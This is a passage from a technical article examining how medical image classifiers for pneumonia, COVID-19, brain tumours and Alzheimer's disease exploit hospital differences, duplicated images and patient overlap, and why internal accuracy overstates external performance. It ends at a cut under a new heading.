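These comparisons don't prove that different pneumonia rates caused the high internal AUC, because the hospitals differed in many other ways. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training cohorts that differed by design only in how pneumonia cases were divided between NIH and Mount Sinai. Each cohort had 10,000 patients from each hospital, an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and equal pneumonia rates for men and women. They trained a new network on each cohort, then tested it on held-out patients from the same cohort and on the Indiana images. The table's AUC for the hospital-only rule comes from the formula above.

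| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital-only rule | Network, internal AUC | Network, Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two hospitals had equal rates of disease, the internal and Indiana AUCs were almost the same. When the rates were 9% and 1%, which Zech and colleagues call a tenfold difference, the internal AUC rose by 7 or 12 points, depending on which hospital had the higher rate. The Indiana AUC didn't rise in either case. In the original data, the hospitals' rates differed about 28-fold.

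The experiment is strong evidence that networks exploit differences in disease rates, because internal AUC rose whichever hospital had more pneumonia. It is weaker evidence that exploiting these differences harms performance at other hospitals. The Indiana AUC was lower in all four unequal cohorts, by 3 to 9 points, but the confidence intervals were wide, and the significance tests compared each network's internal and external results, not the networks with one another.

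A developer can avoid this problem by balancing disease rates across hospitals before training. They can at least report the AUC within each hospital alongside the pooled AUC, which requires no new data.

### COVID-19: positives from one source, negatives from another

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of infected patients and often combined them with older collections of other X-rays. If all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another, the formula for the hospital-only rule gives (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. A network that recognises only the source then has a perfect AUC in internal validation. The same flaw can arise in brain tumour data if the classes come from different collections.

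In another example, Maleki and colleagues paired pneumonia cases from Guangzhou children with healthy adults. A network that learned only to distinguish a child's chest from an adult's would classify every held-out image in such a collection correctly, but would diagnose pneumonia in every healthy child.

The problem is hard to avoid at the start of an epidemic. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 X-rays, taken before the disease emerged, of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. The older X-rays certainly don't show COVID-19, but because they are older, scanners, file formats or patients may differ systematically between the classes.

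Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, of the University of Washington, tested how much the performance of published COVID-19 classifiers might depend on such differences. According to the university's computer science department, the Allen School (2021), they trained several networks on a dataset that replicated the approach in published papers. The networks performed very well on held-out images from the same dataset, but their accuracy fell by half on a second dataset representing new hospitals. Accuracy also depends on class balance, so this drop alone doesn't measure how much worse the networks were at recognizing COVID-19 in the second dataset.

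Examining and altering the images gave more direct evidence. Saliency maps, a form of heatmap, often highlighted left-right markers, image corners or the diaphragm, in addition to the lungs or instead of them. DeGrave and Janizek also swapped the written text between a COVID-19-positive and a negative X-ray and found that the networks' performance depended on it, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. In another test, they used generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The altered images typically fooled the classifiers, so the features that had been changed must have influenced the classifiers' answers. The text swap is especially informative because text markers have no medical meaning, whereas a generative network may also change the lungs.

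Performance on external data dropped in a similar way when the team trained networks on the second dataset, even though it came from a single region and so seemed less likely to contain such shortcuts. Changing the network architecture made little difference. DeGrave and Janizek advise each participating hospital to supply both positive and negative X-rays. Zech's experiment suggests that the proportions should also be similar, because if one hospital supplied nine positives for every one from its partner, a network could still use the hospital as a shortcut.

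A systematic review by Roberts and colleagues (2021) covered models published between January and early October 2020 for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from X-rays and CT scans. According to *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, the review found none robust and reproducible enough for routine clinical use, partly because datasets were too small or too heterogeneous and validation was insufficient. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* attributes the shortage of usable models largely to shortcuts and warns that adding more data doesn't necessarily help. More images from the same two confounded sources would only train the network to tell those sources apart better.

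### COVID-19 models with more believable scores

Very high AUCs for COVID-19 should have looked suspicious, because many infected people have X-rays that seem normal. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* includes 38 X-rays from patients who tested positive but whose original reports were normal. Seven radiologists reviewed them, and none recognised more than two as COVID-19. The paper's model flagged 17. It may have detected signs too faint for the radiologists to see, or it may have used a shortcut, and this result doesn't show which.

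That model's AUC was 0.925 internally and 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets. Its internal accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 52.4% for the average radiologist. However, its sensitivity of 68.3% and specificity of 96.6% imply that about 69% of the internal test images were positive. Labeling every image "COVID-19" would therefore have been about 69% accurate, which is about 17 points above the average radiologist and 8 points below the model.

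*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports more stable performance. Its model had an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from its own source and 0.81, 0.82 and 0.79 on three external datasets, although the patients and the mix of scanner manufacturers differed. At one fixed threshold, sensitivity was 51% internally and 45% to 52% externally, so the model missed about half of the cases everywhere. Still, the internal results would have given doctors elsewhere a rough idea of what to expect.

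How researchers assembled the data may be part of the explanation. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to respond to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast, rather than to disease. If such a network can separate the positive images in a collection from the negative ones, that property is a shortcut there. The test found that both sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three have the same names as the external datasets on which the stable model did well. The test covers only the properties researchers choose to check, so a collection that passes may still contain other shortcuts.

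Performance in live use can still be disappointing. AuntMinnie's *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial* describes a system with an AUC of 0.70 in real time. Its accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 67.8% and 68.6% for two experienced radiologists.

### Seven architectures and four large datasets

Later network designs and much larger public datasets have not removed the problem. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven architectures on each of four collections: CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, ChestX-ray14 from the NIH and PadChest from Spain. The networks predicted pneumonia, collapsed lung, enlarged heart, lung cancer, fluid around the lung and "no finding". Rafferty and Rajan used only X-rays taken from back to front, so that the patient's position would not identify the source.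 The table gives the mean AUC of the seven architectures, calculated from the paper's published figures.

| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Every external average is lower than the internal one for the same training data, and several are close to chance. Different class balances can't explain such low AUCs. Different labelling software also can't explain the 0.52 for networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert, because both collections used the same program.

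These losses are much larger than those in Zech's study, where a network trained at one hospital lost at most nine points at another. Networks that had learned anything about fluid around the lung should do better than chance at a second American hospital. The released files differ in resolution and contrast processing, which may have mattered more here than differences between patients. A DenseNet-161 trained to identify an image's source was correct for 90% of CheXpert images and nearly all images from the other sources.

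Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pairing of training and test datasets matters more than the choice of network. That fits the tests on CheXpert, where every network trained on another dataset had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.65. It fits the tests on PadChest less well, since networks trained on CheXpert had AUCs from 0.54 to 0.88, depending on the architecture. Some of this spread may be noise. PadChest contributed only 48 examples of collapsed lung, so its test portion would have contained about five, yet that label counts for a sixth of the average. All the training runs also used the same random seed, so there is no way to tell how much the results would vary with a different one.

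Thresholds transferred even worse. Rafferty and Rajan chose a threshold for each label on the training hospital's tuning images and kept it fixed. With these thresholds, a ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had an average sensitivity of 99.9% and specificity of 0.1% on MIMIC-CXR. It must have labeled nearly every patient with all five diseases and also with the sixth label, "no finding".

The labels were poor. Two radiologists reviewed 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with 20 for each label. One radiologist agreed with 45% of the pneumonia labels in MIMIC-CXR and the other with 40%. In CheXpert, the figures were 35% and 15%. In one case, the software had labelled an X-ray as pneumonia although the report ruled pneumonia out. At least one radiologist disagreed with the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist on 64 of them.

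Errors on this scale also cast doubt on the internal scores. On average across the six labels, the radiologists agreed with about 55% of the MIMIC-CXR labels they checked. If the errors were random, even a perfect network would have an average AUC of at most about 0.78, according to the earlier formula for label noise. The seven networks averaged 0.86. The audit was small, but the most likely explanation is that the errors were partly predictable from the images and the networks learned to reproduce them. For example, a patient whose report discusses pneumonia only to rule it out may have other visible signs of serious illness.

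Performance also varied with age within a single collection. On CheXpert's test images, a DenseNet-161 had an AUC of 0.88 for patients aged 40 to 64 but 0.60 for those under 40. In ChestX-ray14, the AUC was lowest for patients over 65, at 0.61, compared with 0.94 for those aged 40 to 64. A hospital with a different age profile could therefore get a different overall result even if its images otherwise matched the training hospital's.

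### Models that transferred well

Two studies from Stanford found much better transfer between two of the same institutions. In *CheXpedition*, Rajpurkar, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran ten of the leading entries in a public competition based on CheXpert, unchanged, on 420 X-rays from the NIH. The average AUC for five findings was 0.897, compared with 0.924 on Stanford's own test set. None of the models had trained on tuberculosis, but their scores for consolidation, which tuberculosis often causes, detected it with an average AUC of 0.851 on two other collections.

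The following year, *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) compared eight competition models with radiologists at both institutions. It used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which depends on prevalence.

| | Stanford | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Models, average of five findings | 0.570 | 0.578 |
| Radiologists, average of five findings | 0.568 | 0.537 |
| Models, enlarged heart | 0.643 | 0.517 |
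| Radiologists, enlarged heart | 0.566 | 0.492 |
| Models, consolidation | 0.336 | 0.551 |
| Radiologists, consolidation | 0.359 | 0.455 |

None of the eight models did significantly worse than the radiologists on the NIH images, and five did significantly better. The comparison with radiologists also helps explain the changes in scores for individual findings. The models' score for an enlarged heart fell by 0.126, but the radiologists' score also fell, by 0.074. The NIH cases were therefore probably harder or their labels less consistent, so the models' drop doesn't by itself show a failure to transfer. Both scores rose for consolidation. Other studies could use the same method if the readers at the two sites are similarly skilled.

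These results are hard to reconcile with the average AUC of 0.55 that Rafferty and Rajan's networks had when they moved from CheXpert to ChestX-ray14. The competition entries in *CheXpedition* each combined between 8 and 32 networks, and their developers could use all 224,316 CheXpert X-rays. Rafferty and Rajan kept about 14,000 CheXpert labels after filtering. The 420 NIH images also had new labels from an earlier study instead of the original software-generated ones. The size and quality of the training data, the use of many networks and better test labels may all have contributed to the difference, but neither study separates their effects.

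The good results don't cover pneumonia, which wasn't one of the five findings. The NIH test set also contained at least 50 cases of each finding by the original labels, far more than an ordinary sample of 420 X-rays would, so in practice there would be more false alarms for each true finding. All the entries had also trained on images from one institution, so they couldn't have learned different disease rates for different hospitals.

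An external test can also miss a shortcut that both hospitals share. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled with the condition in the NIH collection show the tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could then do well at any hospital that labels treated patients in the same way, but miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who do not yet have a tube.

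## Brain tumour MRI: duplicate images and a misleading choice of model

An external test can also fail because it includes images the network was trained on. Many researchers copy and repackage the same few public collections of brain scans, so the same image can appear in datasets with different names. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, found duplicates within a popular collection and copies of its images in the separate dataset meant to test networks trained on it.

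Asare trained six networks to sort magnetic resonance images (MRI) of the brain into four classes: glioma (a tumour of the brain's supporting cells), meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain), pituitary tumour and no tumour. Two are convolutional networks, the older design. Two are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate each patch to all the others. The last two are foundation models, which their developers had pretrained on very large image collections for general use. One of these, MedSigLIP-448, was pretrained on medical images paired with text.

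### How the test images got into the training folder

The training collection contains 7,216 images and is available on Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website. Its curator merged three older collections: Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H. The Figshare images come from *Enhanced Performance of Brain Tumor Classification via Tumor Region Augmentation and Partition* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2015). They are 3,064 slices, or single cross-sections, from 233 patients at two Chinese hospitals. The study kept each patient's slices on the same side of the split between training and test data. SARTAJ and Br35H have no patient identifiers. According to the description reposted in Chaki's *Brain Tumor MRI Dataset*, the curator suspected that SARTAJ's gliomas were mislabelled and replaced them with Figshare images.

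The merged collection has a Training folder of 5,616 images and a Testing folder of 1,600, with 400 test images per class. Some of its sources already contained duplicates. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 88 of the 394 test images in SARTAJ are byte-for-byte identical to training images. If a curator merges such sources and then splits the images without first grouping the copies, some images will appear in both the training and test sets.

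Asare looked for copies in two steps. He first gave every image a perceptual hash, a 64-bit code that summarises its coarse pattern of light and dark. This produced 8,922 candidate pairs whose codes differed in at most six bits. But most brain slices are pale ovals on a black background, so images from different patients can have similar codes. Asare therefore shrank both images in each pair to 56 by 56 pixels and accepted the pair only if the correlation between their pixel values was at least 0.95. This left 5,786 pairs, of which 2,077 had one image in each folder. Of the 1,600 test images, 569 (36%) had a near-duplicate in the Training folder. In ten of the accepted pairs, the two images had different diagnoses.

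The second step is essential. When Vangala and colleagues tried a common hash setting on the Guangzhou chest X-rays, it flagged 93% of the test images, although comparing the pixels directly found no duplicates. Their audit of the brain collection used only pixel correlation, with a stricter threshold of 0.98, and found near-duplicates for 28.8% of the test images. At 0.995 it still found them for 27%, so most of these are copies. Some of the additional pairs that Asare accepted may be neighbouring slices of the same tumour, which also leak information. Of the 305 test images that Asare traced to Figshare, 296 came from patients who also had images in the Training folder.

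### What the overlap did to accuracy

The six networks had accuracies of 94.5% to 95.6% on the full test set, but only 90.3% to 91.7% on the 773 images with neither a near-duplicate nor a known patient in the Training folder. The published figures imply that accuracy on the other 827 images was between 98.4% and 99.5%.

The fall of about four points may not be due entirely to leakage, because removing images also changed the class mix. Gliomas were the hardest class for every network, and Asare doesn't give the number left in the clean subset. However, at least 118 of the 400 test gliomas must have been removed because they came from Figshare patients in the Training folder, so gliomas can make up at most 36% of the clean subset. If MedSigLIP's accuracy in each class had stayed the same, the new mix could have lowered its overall accuracy from 95.4% to 93.2% at worst. Its accuracy actually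 fell to 91.2%, so class mix explains at most about half of the fall.

The duplicate images themselves may explain little of the rest. Vangala and colleagues trained nine networks on the collection and removed 460 duplicates from the test set. Balanced accuracy rose by an average of 0.9 points, and it changed by no more than 0.3 points for the networks that scored above 90%. But they kept test images from patients who also appeared in the training set. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (Li and Oluwadare, 2026) reports that this kind of patient overlap raised balanced accuracy by three to five points in the original Figshare data, which contain no exact copies. A stable score after duplicates are removed is therefore poor evidence that a test set is sound.

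The images that remained were probably also harder. The six networks correctly classified 98% or more of the Figshare test images, but only 80% to 85% of those that Asare matched to SARTAJ, some of which may have the wrong labels. SARTAJ and Br35H supplied 98 of the 400 gliomas in the Testing folder but only 12 of the 271 in the validation set, which Asare took from the Training folder. This difference helps to explain why accuracy was higher in validation (98.4% to 99.4%) than on the test set, even though Asare had prevented duplicates and known patients from appearing in both the training and validation sets.

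The classes also come from different sources, as in the early COVID-19 collections. Br35H supplied 391 of the 400 healthy test images. Vangala and colleagues separated tumour from no tumour with 95.9% balanced accuracy using only file properties such as dimensions and compression settings, while a ResNet-50 given the images themselves reached 96.7%. MedSigLIP's errors are consistent with a shortcut based on image source. It classified all 400 healthy images correctly but misclassified 38 of the 96 tumour images matched to Br35H, though those images may simply be difficult or mislabelled. When Asare blanked out the brain, leaving only the background, the networks' accuracy fell to between 26% and 40%, where guessing gives 25%. The networks therefore didn't rely on the background alone, but they could still have used a source's typical contrast and sharpness, which are also visible inside the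 brain.

### An external set that was mostly training data

For external validation, Asare chose a collection of 5,941 images published in July 2026. Its description, *BDNeuro-MRI* (2026), gives a hospital in Bangladesh as the source and calls the images "leakage-free". The creators had removed duplicates and checked that no image appeared in more than one of their own training, validation and test sets, but this check could not detect overlap with other collections.

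Asare ran the same two-step search against the Kaggle collection and found near-duplicates for 4,266 of the images (72%), leaving 1,675 for the external test. A stricter version removed every image with a similar hash, even if the pixels did not match. This left 1,485 images and lowered accuracies by less than one point.

Without the search for duplicates, the external results would have looked much better. MedSigLIP's accuracy on the new images was 77.6%. If it classified 99% of the duplicates correctly, about the same rate as on the 827 overlapping test images, its accuracy on all 5,941 images would have been about 93%.

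The overlap makes the stated origin doubtful, so the remaining 1,675 images may not all come from one Bangladeshi hospital. It doesn't show which collection copied from the other, or whether both took images from a third. The images have no patient identifiers, so the training data could still include other slices from the same patients. The search could also have missed rotated or heavily cropped copies. Asare calls the test partially independent, which seems right.

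Other researchers have overlooked similar overlaps. Abedini, Rahimi and Vaziri (2025), in *General vs Domain-Specific CNNs*, combined the Kaggle collection with SARTAJ and counted 10,287 images. But Vangala and colleagues found that the Kaggle collection contains 83% of SARTAJ, so the combined set probably had only about 7,600 different images. Training on one of these collections and testing on the other would mostly measure accuracy on the training images. After removing the overlap, Vangala and colleagues had 559 of SARTAJ's 3,264 images left for an external test.

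### The best model in validation was the worst outside

Asare ran the six networks unchanged on the 1,675 external images.

| Network | Validation accuracy | Internal test accuracy | Clean subset | External accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP-448 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 99.1% | 95.6% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| Swin-V2-S | 98.6% | 94.5% | 90.3% | 86.0% |
| DINOv2-L | 98.5% | 94.8% | 90.8% | 92.7% |
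| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 98.4% | 95.0% | 90.8% | 93.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 91.7% | 95.0% |

A developer who picked the network with the highest validation accuracy would have chosen MedSigLIP, which did worst on the external images. ViT-L/16, a vision transformer that tied for last in validation, did best on them. MedSigLIP made only three fewer errors than the runner-up on the 1,093 validation images (7 versus 10). After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 15 differences between pairs of networks was statistically significant on the internal test set, but 12 were on the external set.

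Combining the networks didn't protect against a bad choice of model when validation data determined the weights. Asare fitted a weighted average of the six networks' probabilities, which gave MedSigLIP 71% of the weight and had an external accuracy of 78.3%. An equally weighted average had an external accuracy of 95.0%.

Asare trained each network only once, so the ranking may partly reflect luck in training. Vangala and colleagues trained each of their networks three times with different random seeds. The balanced accuracy of one, EfficientNet-B0, had a standard deviation of 0.3 points on the internal test set but 7.6 points on the cleaned SARTAJ images. MedSigLIP's drop of nearly 18 points is large even compared with that variation, but a second run might have shown a much smaller drop.

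It is also too early to attribute MedSigLIP's poor transfer to medical pretraining. Asare suggests that MedSigLIP's internal features contain more information about an image's source, which could improve internal accuracy but reduce external accuracy. A simple classifier using those features could tell Figshare tumours from SARTAJ ones with 86.4% accuracy, but it reached 84.8% with features from ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, which transferred well. MedSigLIP was also trained with smaller batches and different image scaling, and the same settings lowered the internal accuracy of a larger-image version of ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny by 1.7 points.

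### Splitting the fall into recognition and class mix

MedSigLIP's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 77.6%, but the two test sets had very different class balances. Gliomas made up a quarter of the internal set and just over half of the external one. The external share was that high largely because duplicates had been removed. Gliomas were 37% of the full Bangladeshi collection, but they were less likely than the other images to have copies in the Kaggle collection, so a larger proportion of them remained.

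| Class | Share of internal test set | Share of external set | Correct, internal | Correct, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 25% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 67.9% |
| Meningioma | 25% | 18.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| No tumour | 25% | 13.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Pituitary tumour | 25% | 17.0% | 100% | 67.4% |

To separate the two causes, change the class shares and the proportions correct one at a time. With equal shares, accuracy is the same as balanced accuracy, so the internal figure for both is 95.4%. Keeping the shares equal and putting in the external proportions gives the external balanced accuracy, 83.4%. Switching to the external shares then gives 77.6%:

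95.4% − 77.6% = (95.4% − 83.4%) + (83.4% − 77.6%) = 12.0 points + 5.8 points.

About 12 points of the fall therefore come from worse recognition and about 6 from class mix, because gliomas, which the network often missed, were now the most common class. If we change the class shares first, the network's internal proportions give 90.9% on the external mix, so class mix accounts for 4.5 points and worse recognition for 13.3. Neither order is more correct, but in both, most of the fall comes from worse recognition of these images.

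The same calculation shows that overall accuracy can stay stable despite large changes within individual classes. ViT-L/16 had an accuracy of 95.3% internally and 95.0% externally. It recognised 94% of the external gliomas, compared with 84% internally, but did worse on healthy images (down from 99% to 93%) and pituitary tumours (down from 100% to 96%). Four of the other five networks also did better on external gliomas, which supports the suspicion that the internal test set contains unusually hard or mislabelled gliomas.

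The drop in recognition can't be broken down by cause any further, because Asare had no information on the patients' age or sex, or on the scanners and their settings. MedSigLIP may have failed on a different kind of patient, a different kind of image, or tumours at a different stage.

The type of error matters more to a patient than the total number of errors. MedSigLIP made 375 errors on the external set, and about 324 of them were tumours labelled "no tumour". It missed 22% of the tumours in that set, compared with about 2% in the internal test set. If the tumour types occurred in the same proportions among people being scanned as in the external set, it would miss a tumour in about 22 of every 100 people who had one.

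### Why the AUC hardly moved

MedSigLIP's AUC was 0.985 on the internal test set and 0.981 on the external one. Asare calculated an AUC for each of the four classes against the other three and averaged them. Each AUC depends on how different images compare on the same score, such as the glioma score, but the network's diagnosis is the class with the highest of a single image's four scores.

Suppose the network gives a healthy image a 99.99% probability of no tumour and a 0.001% probability of glioma. It gives a glioma image 97% for no tumour and 2% for glioma. The glioma image has the higher glioma score and the healthy image has the higher no-tumour score, so this pair counts as correctly ranked in both AUCs. But the network diagnoses both patients as healthy. If images from a new source raise the no-tumour score of most tumours this way, accuracy can fall sharply while the AUC stays high.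 For example, Asare's weighted average of the six networks had an AUC of 0.994 and the plain average had 0.995, yet their accuracies differed by 17 points.

The Bangladeshi pneumonia results also combined a fairly good ranking with an unusable threshold. Correcting for prevalence would not have fixed the brain tumour results, because the external class mix raises the odds of glioma relative to no tumour only about fourfold, and the glioma image in the example would need an increase of almost 50-fold. Adding a constant to each class's score might restore much of the accuracy, but Asare didn't try this, and finding the constants would require labelled images from the new source.

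Calibration got much worse along with accuracy, though the AUC did not. The expected calibration error rose from 0.039 to 0.205. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on the external images was about 98%, while its accuracy was only 78%. Its probabilities would have given a doctor little warning of its errors.

### Temperature scaling on data that are too easy

Before any of these tests, Asare had tried to improve the probabilities with temperature scaling. The number that divides the logits is the temperature, T:

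probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / sum over all classes j of exp(z_j / T),

where z_k is the logit for class k. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the classes stays the same, so the diagnosis and the accuracy don't change. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the validation images.

All the fitted temperatures were between 0.58 and 0.68, so the correction made every network more confident. Asare had trained the networks with label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence by setting the target probability for the correct class at 92.5% instead of 100%. This left them underconfident on the validation images, where they were right 98% or 99% of the time, so the correction was appropriate there.

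The internal test set was harder, and the correction raised log loss there for every network because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. MedSigLIP's log loss rose from 0.234 to 0.270. If the network gives an image 92.5% for one class and 2.5% for each of the others, MedSigLIP's temperature of 0.578 changes these figures to 99.4% and 0.2%. The loss then falls from 0.08 to 0.01 if the first class is correct, but rises from 3.7 to 6.3 if another class is. One such mistake cancels the gain from about 35 correct predictions, so the correction helps only if fewer than about 2.7% of such predictions are wrong. MedSigLIP's error rate was 0.6% in validation and 4.6% on the test set.

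Expected calibration error, however, improved for all six networks, falling from 0.062 to 0.031 for ViT-L/16. A network that changes from somewhat too cautious to slightly too confident can improve on this measure even though its mistakes now add more to the log loss. Researchers who report only calibration error would miss the higher log loss.

Chest X-ray networks have had the same problem, because a temperature fitted on one source contains no information about how the next source will differ. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on CheXpert and applied them unchanged to MIMIC-CXR. Calibration error stayed about the same or got slightly worse, while the networks became more confident in their wrong answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a temperature fitted on clear satellite images did not correct the probabilities for heavily clouded ones.

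## Alzheimer's disease MRI: many slices, few patients, different ages

Asare found copied brain tumour images by comparing pixels. That method misses leaks in which different images of the same person appear in both the training and test sets, a common fault in research on Alzheimer's disease. One MRI scan of the head yields a hundred or more slices, so a few hundred people can supply tens of thousands of images. If slices of one brain are in both sets, a network can score well by recognising the brain instead of the disease.

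### Three research cohorts

Most researchers in this field use the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), which began in 2003 and recruited more than 1,650 people across North America. The Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL) enrolled about 1,100 people and follows diagnostic and scanning protocols similar to ADNI's. The first release of the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS) contains 416 people aged 18 to 96 from Washington University's MRI studies.

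The people in OASIS differ from typical clinic patients. Marcus, Wang and colleagues (2007) report in *Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS)* that the older participants came from a research centre that recruited mainly through media appeals and word of mouth, and that 80% of the centre's volunteers had contacted it themselves. The organisers excluded anyone with a serious head injury, a significant stroke, major depression or another cause of dementia, all of which a hospital would see.

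Doctors grade dementia on the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), where 0 means none, 0.5 very mild, 1 mild, 2 moderate and 3 severe. The table describes the people whose scans Samper-González, Burgos and colleagues (2018) used in *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease*.

| | ADNI | AIBL | OASIS, aged 61 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 418 | 442 | 93 |
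| People with Alzheimer's | 342 | 72 | 100 |
| Healthy people per patient | 1.2 | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Mean age, healthy people | 74.7 | 72.5 | 76.8 |
| Mean age, patients | 75.0 | 73.4 | 76.8 |
| Patients with very mild dementia | 48% | 43% | 70% |

Calling everyone healthy would be 86% accurate in AIBL, 55% in ADNI and 48% in OASIS, so plain accuracy is a poor way to compare results across the three datasets. ADNI and AIBL also include people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), whose memory or thinking has measurably declined but not far enough to count as dementia. OASIS has no MCI group, and everyone there with a CDR above 0 counts as having Alzheimer's.

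### What a split by slice measures

Neighbouring slices of one brain show nearly the same folds and fluid-filled spaces, and every slice is labelled with that person's diagnosis. A network that learns which shapes belong to which person can therefore correctly classify new slices from the same people without learning any signs of Alzheimer's. Splitting the data by patient, so that no one has slices in both the training and test sets, prevents this.

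Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, compared dividing the data by patient with dividing it by slice. They trained three networks each way, using five-fold cross-validation. Half the people in each sample were healthy, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows the average test accuracy of the three networks.

| Data | People | Split by patient | Split by slice |
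|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 200 | 67% | 97% |
| ADNI | 200 | 68% | 96% |
| OASIS, small samples | 34 | 55% | 99% |
| OASIS, random diagnoses | 200 | 51% | 95% |
| Early Parkinson's disease | 200 | 48% | 95% |

In the most telling test, Yagis and colleagues assigned each person a diagnosis at random. The labels held no information about disease, yet the networks still scored 95% when the split was by slice. Zhang and colleagues' networks also memorised random labels, but they fell to chance on new photographs. The networks in the Yagis study did well on the test images because those images came from people whose labels they had already memorised.

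Compared with the 200-person OASIS sample, the small samples gave lower accuracy when split by patient but higher accuracy when split by slice. With only 34 people, a network has less to learn from but also fewer brains to memorise. The gap between the two accuracies can vary. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks badly overfitted the training data, and better training might have raised the patient-level accuracy.

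### 488 images of two people

A public collection of OASIS slices contains 86,437 images in four classes, and 488 of the images show moderate dementia. Zuniga, Orozco-Rosas and Picos used it to compare ten convolutional networks in *A comparison of CNN architectures for Alzheimer's disease detection in single-view MRI* (August 2026).

OASIS's *Cross-Sectional Data Across the Adult Lifespan* (2007), which documents the original scans, lists only two people with moderate dementia, one in their seventies and one in their eighties. Each participant was scanned three or four times in a single session. All four class counts in the slice collection are multiples of 61, so each scan probably contributed 61 slices. The 488 moderate-dementia slices would then come from eight scans, four of each person. Because the repeat scans show the same brain minutes apart, the 488 images contain only about 122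 different views.

Zuniga and colleagues wanted equal classes, so they capped each at 800 training, 200 validation and 150 test images. Moderate dementia had too few images for that, so they used 100 for training, 200 for validation and 150 for testing. They showed the network each of those 100 training images about eight times per round, with small changes in angle and brightness. They split the images by slice.

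The best network, VGG16, classified 572 of the 600 test images correctly (95.3%). The other nine networks scored between 88.2% and 94.0%. The table compares VGG16's results with the number of people in each class. The scan counts were calculated by assuming 61 slices per scan, and the number of people comes from the OASIS documentation.

| Class | Images | Scans | People | Training images per person | Test images correct |
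|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dementia | 67,222 | 1,102 | 316 | 2.5 | 88.0% |
| Very mild | 13,725 | 225 | 70 | 11 | 94.7% |
| Mild | 5,002 | 82 | 28 | 29 | 98.7% |
| Moderate | 488 | 8 | 2 | 50 | 100% |

The perfect score for moderate dementia is meaningless as a measure of diagnosis. This class has only two people, and putting different people in the training, validation and test sets takes at least three. Even if a network had recognised both without having seen either before, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 16% to 100%.

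In the other classes, too, the network did better the more slices per person it was trained on. Memorising people would produce this pattern. Zuniga and colleagues instead attribute the errors between no dementia and very mild dementia to how similar those brains look, which is also plausible, since severe disease is easier to see. Severity and training images per person rise together in this collection, so the results can't separate the two explanations.

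Zuniga and colleagues list the slice-level split as a limitation but argue that their ranking of the networks remains valid because all ten had the same test. That doesn't follow, because the test may rank the networks by how well they memorise brains, and Asare's best network in validation was the worst on outside images. Zuniga and colleagues also take the small gap between validation and test accuracy as a sign that the networks did not seriously overfit, but slices of the same people were probably in both sets.

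The balanced test set also affects the 95.3% accuracy. With the same per-class results at the collection's natural proportions, VGG16 would be about 90% accurate, while calling every slice healthy would be 78% accurate. The 95.3% measures how well the network classifies new slices, mostly from people whose other slices it was trained on, in an artificial mix of classes. It gives little idea of how the network would do on a new patient.

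### How common the fault is

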